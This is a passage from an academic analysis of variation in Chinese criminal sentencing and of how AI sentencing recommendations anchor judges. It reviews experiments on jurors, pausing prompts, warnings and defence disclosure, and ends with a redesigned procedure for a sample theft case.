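In the study of Beijing judgments, Wu develops the opposing argument that nobody has a better standard than what judges usually do. The study covers 47,655 prison sentences that 340 judges in the city's lowest courts gave between 2014 and 2020.

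Wu first divided the variation in sentences into variation between judges and variation within each judge's caseload. The judge's share is the between-judge variation divided by the total. For theft, this is 18.08 / (18.08 + 214.20), or 7.8 per cent.

| Offence | Variance between judges | Variance within caseloads | Judge's share | Standard deviation between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 18.08 | 214.20 | 7.8% | 4.3 months |
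| Fraud | 125.30 | 1,944.70 | 6.1% | 11.2 months |
| Intentional injury | 23.14 | 182.34 | 11.3% | 4.8 months |
| Robbery | 105.10 | 1,393.80 | 7.0% | 10.3 months |
| Causing a traffic accident | 7.65 | 137.22 | 5.3% | 2.8 months |

Wu suggests that the judge's share of the variation is highest for injury because judges have to weigh provocation, family quarrels and other matters that have no fixed scale. To show what this means for a defendant, Wu applies a 10 per cent difference to a three-year sentence and gets about four months, but a share of the variance is not a percentage of the sentence. The last column, the square root of the variance between judges, is a better guide to how far a typical judge is from the average. It is largest for fraud, at about 11 months, although the judge's share of the variation in fraud sentences is one of the smallest.

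These figures may overstate the judges' influence because Wu does not describe any adjustment for the facts of each case at this stage. Chinese courts assign most cases at random, which reduces this problem, but a judge in a district with larger frauds would still look severe.

In the second stage, Wu did adjust for facts such as the amount stolen, any confession and previous convictions, and then measured how far each judge was from the collective average. Depending on the offence, 22 to 28 per cent of judges were more than one standard deviation from the average, and 6 to 9 per cent more than two. Wu would leave the majority alone and ask supervisors to examine the rest, especially judges who are far from the average for several offences.

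A threshold based on standard deviations will always flag some outliers. If a display halved every judge's distance from the average, the standard deviation would also halve, and the program would flag the same judges. Some judges will also cross the threshold by chance, because the judges averaged only 11 robbery cases each.

Chance could explain most of the overlap between offences too. Wu found that 73 of the 340 judges were more than one standard deviation from the average for at least two offences. On average, each judge handled just over three of the five offences, and about a quarter of the results were outside the threshold. If those results had fallen on judges at random, about 65 to 75 judges would have had two or more. There is slightly better evidence that some judges were generally harsh or lenient. Wu found 27 judges who were harsh for at least two offences and 22 who were lenient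 for at least two, compared with roughly 21 to 27 and 17 to 21 expected by chance.

The case for using collective experience does not depend on those counts. The guidelines leave judges so much room that almost any sentence complies with them. For example, they allow a reduction of 10 to 50 per cent for offenders aged 16 or 17, so a baseline of ten years can become anything from five to nine years. Compliance therefore can't show whether a judge has chosen well within the permitted range.

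Wu argues that judges' shared practice can show reasoned consistency, because it responds to changes in society. The guidelines let judges add 10 to 40 per cent to a repeat offender's sentence. If repeat offending became less of a problem, most judges might gradually move towards adding 10 per cent. A judge who kept adding 40 per cent would still be following the guidelines, but would not be applying what colleagues had learned from their cases.

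Similar sentences are persuasive evidence of reasoned consistency as long as the judges reach their views separately. Suppose 100 judges independently estimate the right sentence, each with a typical error of four months. Their errors mostly cancel, so the average is typically off by only 4 / √100 = 0.4 months. If all of them give half weight to a displayed sentence that is five months too high, the average will be about 2.5 months too high, and adding more judges will not correct it. Later agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks if these influenced sentences are added to the database and shape later recommendations.

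Wu's benchmark could then flag the wrong judges. If sentences in a court had drifted to 40 months, a judge who still gave the correct 30 would appear unusually lenient. Wu accepts that the calculation is only a first step. Other members of the panel, the adjudication committee or a superior may have influenced the sentence, so supervisors should interview the judge before drawing conclusions. Judges should also know that an algorithm is monitoring them and be able to challenge it.

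### Jurors who see other awards

Experiments on compensation have tested whether information from earlier cases improves decisions or just makes them more alike. American jurors get little help in deciding how much to award for pain and suffering, and their awards vary enormously. Bavli and Mozer (2019), in *The Effects of Comparable-Case Guidance on Awards for Pain and Suffering*, ran two randomised trials with about 5,500 and 2,500 people recruited online. Participants read a short case and decided how much to award for pain and suffering or in punitive damages. In one case, a car manufacturer had concealed a fault in its airbags. The first trial had 22 versions, which differed in what, if anything, participants learned about earlier awards.

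Bavli and Mozer judged accuracy by both variance and bias. They illustrate the trade-off with a case where the correct award is $100,000. If four juries award $0, $50,000, $150,000 and $200,000, their average is correct, but each award is off by at least $50,000. If they instead award $90,000, $93,000, $97,000 and $100,000, their average is $5,000 too low, but each award is within $10,000 of the correct amount. The typical error (root mean squared error) is about $79,000 for the first group and $6,000 for the second.

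In the trials, information about earlier awards made participants' awards vary less, and this benefit far outweighed any shift in the average. This was true even when the researchers deliberately chose earlier awards that did not suit the case. Participants' written explanations also suggested that the information may have led them to think more analytically.

In an earlier experiment, which Bavli and Mozer consider the closest to their own, Michael Saks and colleagues showed mock jurors past awards in several forms. A range, an average with a range, and a set of examples all reduced the variation in the jurors' awards and distorted the amounts little or not at all. A cap on awards worked poorly and sometimes made them larger and more variable. However, the researchers had matched the past awards to the test cases beforehand, so the results show the effect of guidance that fits the case.

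Both experiments are good evidence that comparable awards can reduce scatter without moving the average much. They cannot show that the original average was right. Bavli and Mozer define the correct award as the average that people would give without guidance. By their account, the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld had objected that if past awards are arbitrary, relying on them may only ensure that like cases all get inappropriate awards. Treating people's unguided average as correct leaves his objection unanswered.

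Bavli and Mozer call their definition conservative because it counts any shift in the average as harmful, even one that corrects an existing error. But it can understate harm when guidance pushes people further in a direction where they were already wrong. In the example of the three judges, the unaided average is 32 months, two months above the true answer of 30. Displaying 48 months appears to raise the mean squared error from 56 to 78 if we treat 32 as correct, but measured against 30, the error rises from 60 to 114.

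Judges' sentences for theft also vary less than awards by jurors who have no idea what an injury is worth, so a display has less variation to remove. Suppose Beijing's judges are right on average for theft, with a standard deviation of 4.3 months between them, as in Wu's figures, and all give half weight to the display. The display would then do more harm than good if it were more than roughly 7.4 months off. An ordinary prediction may well be closer than that, but software that misread 8,000 yuan as 80,000 could easily be further off. The real limit would be higher if the display also made each judge more consistent from case to case, and lower if Wu's figure partly reflects differences in the judges' cases.

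### Three signs that judges are reasoning

Researchers should be able to distinguish reasoned consistency from convergence by varying what the software displays. Judges who reason consistently depart from a displayed case when it differs in a relevant way, give reasons that fit the facts before them, and reach the same result when the software shows a different but equally apt case.

An experiment could test the first and third signs together. Suppose a judge would give 8 months for the 8,000-yuan theft without being shown an earlier case. The researchers find two earlier cases that independent lawyers consider good matches, one with a sentence of 7 months and one with 11. They also find two poor matches with the same sentences, and show each judge one of the four cases at random. The table gives the sentences that three kinds of judge would choose, assuming that a judge influenced by the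 displayed sentence gives it half weight.

| Displayed case | Applies a settled scale | Learns only from apt cases | Moves towards any display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apt, 7 months | 8 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Apt, 11 months | 8 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Poor match, 7 months | 8 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Poor match, 11 months | 8 | 8 | 9.5 |

The judges in the last column converge on what the software displays. Those in the middle column are harder to classify, because a relevant case is evidence of what the sentence should be. But two identical defendants would still get 7.5 and 9.5 months because the software had picked different cases for their judges. The court would not be treating like cases alike, even though each judge would be reasonable. If the software showed every judge the same case, the sentences would all agree, and the court's own statistics would not reveal the software's influence.

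Experimental results are mixed. The Zhejiang judges seemed to respond to how closely a precedent matched their war crimes appeal, which suggests they considered its relevance. In the larger seven-country study, a randomly chosen sentence had more influence than the precedent, which looks more like convergence than reasoned consistency.

Reasons that fit the facts are the least reliable of the three signs. Cai describes a practice that Chinese scholars call "confirmatory standardisation", in which judges decide on a sentence first and then work backwards to the starting point and percentages that would produce it. Judges could justify a sentence copied from a screen in the same way. Wang defends working backwards, arguing that experienced judges often sense the result first and that this result is acceptable if the law supports it and it passes the guideline steps. But the steps are a useful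 check only if they rule out some results, and with a baseline of ten years and a reduction of 10 to 50 per cent for youth, they would support a displayed sentence of five, seven or nine years equally well.

Researchers could make the test stricter by removing the sentence from each judgment and asking other lawyers to work it out from the reasons. If judges who saw 7 months and judges who saw 11 months gave different sentences, but lawyers could not tell their reasons apart, the difference probably came from the number they saw. Ordinary Chinese judgments would not suit this test well. According to Cai, their explanations of sentences tend to be brief and formulaic, so lawyers might fail to work out the sentence whether or not the judge had used software. Researchers would have to ask the judges for fuller reasons.

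### Before and after a court adopts a tool

Court records can show whether sentences became more alike after a change, but they rarely show why. The before-and-after research that Wu cites found that sentencing in China's lower courts became markedly clearer and more stable after the Supreme People's Court issued its sentencing guidelines. Those guidelines were written rules, not software. Judges could read and argue about them, so the improvement may reflect shared reasoning, but sentencing would also have become more stable if judges had all adopted the same starting points without much thought.

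A study of software would face the same difficulty. Suppose a court installs a tool that suggests theft sentences suited to each case, and its judges give the suggestions half weight. On Wu's figures, the variance between judges would fall from 18.08 to 4.52. If the variation between cases stayed the same, the share of variation due to the judge would drop from 7.8 to about 2.1 per cent. It would drop by the same amount if every suggestion were six months too high, because adding the same error to every sentence does not change the spread.

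Other changes could reduce the spread at the same time. The court might revise its guidelines, prosecutors might start recommending exact sentences, or judges might be avoiding warnings that a supervisor would see. Comparing courts that adopted the tool at different times would help researchers rule out national changes. But this comparison would still measure only how much the tool reduced variation, which could result from either reasoned consistency or convergence.

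The choice of measure can make sentencing look better than it is. *人工智能辅助法官决策研究* scores each type of crime by dividing the median gap between courts' sentences and a model's predictions by the median sentence. A high score is meant to indicate inconsistent sentencing, but it could also mean that the model predicts sentences for that crime badly. If a court then showed judges the predictions and they gave them half weight, every gap would halve and the score would fall, even if the predictions were wrong. Legal experts also examined two of the cases the study had flagged. Their review is a more independent check than the score, but two cases are too few to show how often a flagged sentence is mistaken.

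A better before-and-after study would check whether judges still treated different cases differently. Suppose that, for one class of theft, first offenders get 8 months on average and repeat offenders get 12. If the software shows judges a typical sentence of 10 months in every case and they give it half weight, the averages become 9 and 11. Sentences are now closer together, but the gap between the two groups has shrunk from four months to two because judges are giving less weight to criminal record, which is relevant. If judges had become more consistent in their reasoning, they would differ less from one another, but the gap between first and repeat offenders would remain.

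This test would not detect judges converging on the software's recommendations when those recommendations already distinguished between the groups. If the software displayed 8 months for first offenders and 12 for repeat offenders, judges who copied it would preserve the gap.

Mistakes in the software would reveal the difference, just as errors on Maryland's sentencing forms revealed the forms' influence. Researchers could look for cases where the program misread the amount stolen or overlooked a previous conviction, then compare the sentences with those in similar cases that it read correctly. If judges were applying the relevant reasons to the facts in the file, sentences should be about the same in both groups. If they were following the display, they would give longer sentences when the program overstated the amount and shorter ones when it missed a conviction. The researchers would need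 to find the mistakes by checking a random sample of files, because judges report only the mistakes they notice.

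## Displays and procedures that may weaken the pull

If a court finds that its judges are following the software's mistakes, it could change when they see the output, what the output contains, or what they must do before and after reading it. Researchers have tested several of these changes, though mostly on lay people and doctors.

### Deciding before the advice appears

If a judge writes down a provisional sentence before seeing a recommendation, the recommendation can't influence that first figure. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether this order also protects the final decision. In their first experiment, 150 lay people from Spain judged a homicide, a threat and a trespass. For each case they read seven witness statements that all supported the same conclusion, and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium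 or low. A fictitious AI system also gave a rating, which agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

About half the participants gave their own verdict first and then confirmed or changed the AI's. The others took the two steps in the opposite order. The table shows how many agreed with the witnesses in the third case.

| Order | Own verdict | Response to the AI's verdict |
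|---|---|---|
| Own verdict first | 49 of 74 (66%) | 32 of 74 (43%) |
| AI's verdict first | 28 of 76 (37%) | 26 of 76 (34%) |

People who decided first gave much better verdicts of their own, but most of that advantage disappeared once they saw the AI's mistake. In the end, 43 per cent of them were right, against 34 per cent of the others, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.256). Only 10 of the 74 who decided first adopted the AI's verdict outright. There were three options, so the other 32 who ended up wrong must have chosen "medium", a compromise between the witnesses' evidence and the AI's verdict.

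A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers and nine cases, gave a similar result. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who had not yet seen the AI's mistaken rating put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, while those who had seen it put it at 28. But after both groups had responded to the AI, about 30 per cent of each were right in all three cases where it was wrong.

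The provisional decision is still worth recording, because it shows what the person thought before seeing the AI's output. Agudo and colleagues suggest letting people decide first, using the AI only to point out possible errors, and having a third party settle any disagreement. In a Chinese court, the third party could be another judge who has read the file but not seen the recommended sentence. Agudo and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and it would take up a second judge's time.

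Deciding first may also make good advice less useful. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists accepted an AI's recommendation more readily when it matched their own judgment. A judge who has provisionally chosen the wrong sentence might therefore dismiss a recommendation that would have corrected it.

In China, the court would have to hide the prosecutor's recommended sentence as well as the software's figure, because the prosecutor's recommendation normally reaches the judge with the case. The judge's provisional sentence would also have to stay private. On the monitored platform that Fan describes, a judge who expects a superior to compare the provisional sentence with the software's figure may enter whatever the software is likely to recommend. Shenzhen's judges already tend to decide before a model drafts their reasons,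 but that habit doesn't show whether recording a private provisional sentence would change the final one. The participants in Agudo and colleagues' study were lay people deciding guilt, not judges choosing the length of a sentence.

### Ranges, conflicting cases and distributions

The software could show a range of seven to ten months instead of a single figure of 8.4. *The Interval Anchoring Effect* reports four experiments, on quite different subjects, that compared single figures with ranges. Both strongly influenced people's answers, and their effects did not differ significantly.

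That does not prove the two are equally strong, because an experiment can miss a small difference. Lin and Li did find a difference in real drunk-driving sentences, though a range also gives a Chinese judge more legal freedom. Zhou Guangquan (2020), in *量刑的实践及其未来走向*, defends ranges for a reason that does not depend on whether they weaken anchoring. Zhou argues that a defendant's culpability supports a range of sentences rather than one exact figure, and therefore doubts that prosecutors can make their recommendations exact.

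To test the formats on judges, researchers could show some of them a recommendation of 8.5 months, some a range of 7 to 10, and some a range of 4 to 13, all centred on 8.5. Other judges would see the same formats moved up by four months. If the average sentence rose by two months in every format, the weight would be 2 / 4 = 0.5 throughout, and widening the range would not have weakened the pull.

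Showing several earlier cases with different outcomes gives the judge no single number to move towards. The closest evidence is Imhoff and Nickolaus's study of the German law students who read two opposing demands. They estimated that each extra month in the prosecution's demand added 0.29 months to the sentence, and each extra month in the defence's added 0.37. Suppose a judge who would give the 8,000-yuan thief 8 months sees two well-matched cases, with sentences of 7 and 11 months, and gives each a weight of 0.3. The sentence would be 0.4 × 8 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.3 × 11 = 8.6 months. If the judge saw only the 11-month case and gave it a weight of 0.5, the sentence would be 9.5 months.

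The drawback is more variation between judges. When the two demands were 30 months apart, the standard deviation of the students' sentences was 14 months in one order and 21 in the other. When the demands were 126 months apart but had the same average, the standard deviations were 31 and 28 months. If judges see conflicting cases, some may follow one and some another, as the students apparently did. This would reduce a shared error but make the court's sentences less uniform, so a court that evaluated its software by uniformity would probably remove the feature.

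A full distribution of past sentences, broken down by features such as the amount stolen and any earlier conviction, describes past practice without recommending anything. That distinction mattered in *Just Following AI Orders*, where clinicians and lay people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. They chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men when a biased algorithm recommended what to do. When the algorithm gave only descriptive flags, their decisions stayed as unbiased as they had been without advice.

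The peak of a distribution could still act as an anchor, though. Reading three real awards from other cases only partly protected the Ohio judges from anchoring. The $10 million figure from the television show no longer raised their median award, but the $150,000 figure still lowered it by $250,000.

The features shown on the screen must also be the ones that produced the result. *Explainability Obligation of Judicial Artificial Intelligence in the Context of XAI* argues that explanations generated after the fact do not meet the standard of judicial candour, and that courts should use inherently intelligible systems for the key steps of a decision. A program that sorts past thefts by amount stolen and criminal record would meet that standard more easily than a neural network with a list of plausible factors added afterwards.

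### Making people stop and think

Doctors and pilots use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt quick, habitual judgments. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI that was correct for 75 per cent of the meals offered a suggestion and an explanation. Some people saw these at once, while others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them.

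| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown at once | Had to decide, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing people to pause raised their accuracy on the meals the AI got wrong from 8 to 27 per cent, although people with no AI still did much better. Accuracy over all the meals hardly changed, which implies that forcing slightly reduced accuracy when the AI was right. That accuracy was (56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75 = 72 per cent when the advice was shown at once and (57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75 = 67 per cent with forcing. The difference may be due to chance, but if it is real, a court that used forcing would lose some of the program's help and gain some protection against its mistakes. That could be worthwhile if the mistakes are serious, such as reading 8,000 yuan as 80,000.

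Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three designs, so their experiment gives no reason to prefer a provisional decision to a 30-second wait. People also gave lower ratings to the designs that reduced their reliance most. Chinese judges are allowed to stop using AI assistance at any time, so some might abandon a version that made them work harder. The benefit was also uneven across people. When the AI was wrong, the designs raised the share of best substitutions from 2 to 11 per cent among people who enjoy demanding thought. Among the others, the share rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which was not a significant increase.

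Later evidence is less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into assessments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What*, a review of how people use language models in decisions, cites work in which forcing worsened automation bias, and notes that doctors can tire of alerts. Chinese judges who already receive many warnings might dismiss one more without reading it.

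Another form of forcing is to prompt the judge to argue the opposite, for example by writing down why the recommended sentence might be wrong. This should help if anchoring works by changing which facts come to mind, but may do little if anchoring only distorts the judge's sense of scale. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) says the meal experiment showed that people rely less on an AI when they must consider why it might be wrong, but none of the experiment's three designs asked them to do that.

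O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, randomly assigned physicians to diagnose a simulated case with or without a debiasing exercise. The exercise did not improve the physicians' accuracy, although they believed it had. A court that asked its judges whether a reflection prompt helped could easily get the same misleading answer.

Making the output easier to check may work better than making people pause. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A link from "8,000 yuan" to the relevant page of the valuation report would meet that condition because the judge could check the amount in seconds, but a paragraph explaining why a model predicts 8.4 months probably would not.

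### Written warnings about the algorithm

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court required algorithmic risk scores used in sentencing to come with written warnings (Harvard Law Review, *State v. Loomis*, 2017). In *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (2021), Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested such warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, using 50 past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended.

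The warnings changed participants' risk estimates and their confidence in them, but not their bail decisions. Participants also did not become better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years. Engel and Grgić-Hlača got essentially the same results when they put the warnings in plain language and added that the machine's predictions were not very accurate.

A yes-or-no decision can stay the same even when the estimate behind it changes. Someone who refuses bail whenever they put the risk above 50 per cent will still refuse it after lowering their estimate from 60 to 55 per cent. A prison term can change by a month or two, so a warning that did not affect bail decisions might still affect sentences, though this experiment cannot show whether it would.

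Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, report a better outcome. In three experiments set in medicine, warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. The tasks differ too much for the newer study to overturn the older one. People may be able to guard against an error more easily when they know what it looks like. If so, the warning "this program sometimes misreads handwritten amounts" would help a judge more than a general statement that algorithms have limits. An experimenter could test this by showing judges one warning or the other, then giving them files in which the program had misread the amount.

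### Reasons for following as well as departing

A duty to explain departures makes following the cheaper choice. The earlier condition for departing from a recommendation, B > E + R + L, includes the effort E of explaining the departure. If following also requires an explanation, and that takes effort F, the condition becomes

B > (E − F) + R + L.

In the earlier invented example, the benefit B was 5 hours and the burdens were 5.5, so the judge followed a recommendation they thought was wrong. If following the recommendation and departing from it each take an hour to explain, the burdens fall to 4.5 and the judge departs.

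An hour-long note for each case would be impractical for a Shenzhen judge with 744 cases a year, since it would take more than a third of a 2,000-hour working year. But the note can be short, because only the difference between E and F affects the choice. A ten-minute note for either decision would have the same effect and take 124 hours a year. If the judge wrote notes for only one case in ten, picked at random by software before the decision, they would take about 12 hours a year.

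Requiring equal explanations for following and departing from a recommendation would not change the burdens of review and blame (R and L), so following it would still protect a judge from blame, as Albright described in Kentucky. Courts could reduce the difference in R between following and departing by having colleagues review a random sample of all sentences, including those that match the recommendation. *Justification and Risk Elimination of Artificial Intelligence Assisting Criminal Procedure Decision-making* goes further, proposing to reform the system for assessing judges and counter their "technology superstition".

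The wording of the duty to explain also matters, because a judge can write "The recommendation is appropriate" in five seconds without thinking. A better form would require one fact that supports the sentence and one that counts against it, whether or not the judge follows the recommendation. China's 2020 rules on case searches already require judges to explain why they follow or depart from earlier cases, so a court could study how well those explanations work before requiring more. A stricter test would randomly assign similar court divisions to explain only departures, both choices or neither. Researchers would then compare how often judges in each group rejected recommendations that independent reviewers considered mistaken.

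### Showing the defence what the judge saw

The defence has the strongest motive to find a mistake that lengthens a sentence, but it can't challenge a display it hasn't seen. Hong (2025), in *Challenges and Reshaping of AI-assisted Sentencing from the Perspective of Due Process*, warns that automated decisions can leave the parties with no real part in the proceedings. Feng Yikai (2023), in *Reevaluation and Reshaping of Procedural Justice in the Scenario of AI-Assisted Sentencing*, proposes new rights concerning algorithms and a litigation-style procedure for sentencing algorithms' decisions, including hearings on objections to the system's opinion. Feng would also restrict the systems to minor cases.

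The restriction to minor cases limits the damage from any one mistake. But a busy judge is likely to give these cases the least time, and a defendant with only a duty lawyer may have nobody to prepare an objection. Li Siyuan (2022), in *人工智能时代被告人质证权实现中的隐忧及其消解*, proposes extending the defendant's right to challenge evidence to cover data, and strengthening defence lawyers' ability to work with technology. The extended right might help few defendants unless their lawyers gain that ability.

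Zhang Peizheng (2025), in *論刑事算法開示制度*, calls for a special procedure to disclose algorithms that produce evidence, such as programs that match faces or analyse DNA, because the defence usually doesn't get to see them. In a theft case, a copy of the judge's screen would probably help the defence more than the source code. The lawyer could then spot the figure of 80,000 yuan, or point out that the thief in the displayed case had a previous conviction. Zhou argues that judges may change a recommended sentence when a lawyer raises a sound objection, whatever the prosecutor and the defendant have agreed.

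Disclosing the recommended sentence could backfire if the number also influences the defence lawyer, as prosecutors' demands did in Germany. The lawyer should therefore propose a sentence before seeing the recommendation, as the judge does.

Telling the public that a judge reviewed the recommendation does not ensure that the review was careful. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to evaluate decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants considered a decision by an algorithm alone less fair than one by a human. Even minimal human review of the algorithm's recommendation closed this gap overall, but only narrowed it among Black liberals. Public confidence is therefore a poor sign that judges are checking the software carefully.

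### The theft case in a different order

In the 8,000-yuan theft case, a court could combine the more promising remedies and leave out the single recommended figure and the general warning.

1. The screen lists the amount, the confession, the repayment and any convictions, with a link from each to the relevant page of the file. It shows no sentence. If the program has entered 80,000 yuan, the judge corrects it here.
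2. The judge reads the file with the prosecutor's figure hidden and enters a private provisional sentence, such as 8 months. The defence lawyer separately proposes 6.
3. The software shows two well-matched cases in random order, with sentences of 7 and 11 months. It highlights what differs from the present case as well as what is the same, including the previous conviction of the thief who got 11 months.
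4. The judge sees the distribution of past sentences for similar amounts, divided by criminal record and repayment. The prosecutor's and the defence's figures appear only now.
5. Both parties receive copies of these screens and can object before the judge decides.
6. The judge sets the sentence. If the software selected this case for a note at the outset, the judge gives one fact for the sentence and one against it, and a colleague reviews the file.

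A judge who reads the cases carefully should give the 11-month sentence little weight, because the present defendant has no record. If the final sentence is nevertheless 9 months, a reviewer can see from the provisional figure of 8 that something after the second step changed the judge's mind, and may be able to tell from the note whether it was a fact or just a number.

Under the new order, a judge who firmly preferred 8 months would still face pressure from Article 201 to accept a prosecutor's 9. An extra 15 minutes per case would also add 186 hours to a Shenzhen judge's yearly work. A court might therefore use the full procedure only for disputed cases and a random sample of the rest, but keep the linked facts for every case.
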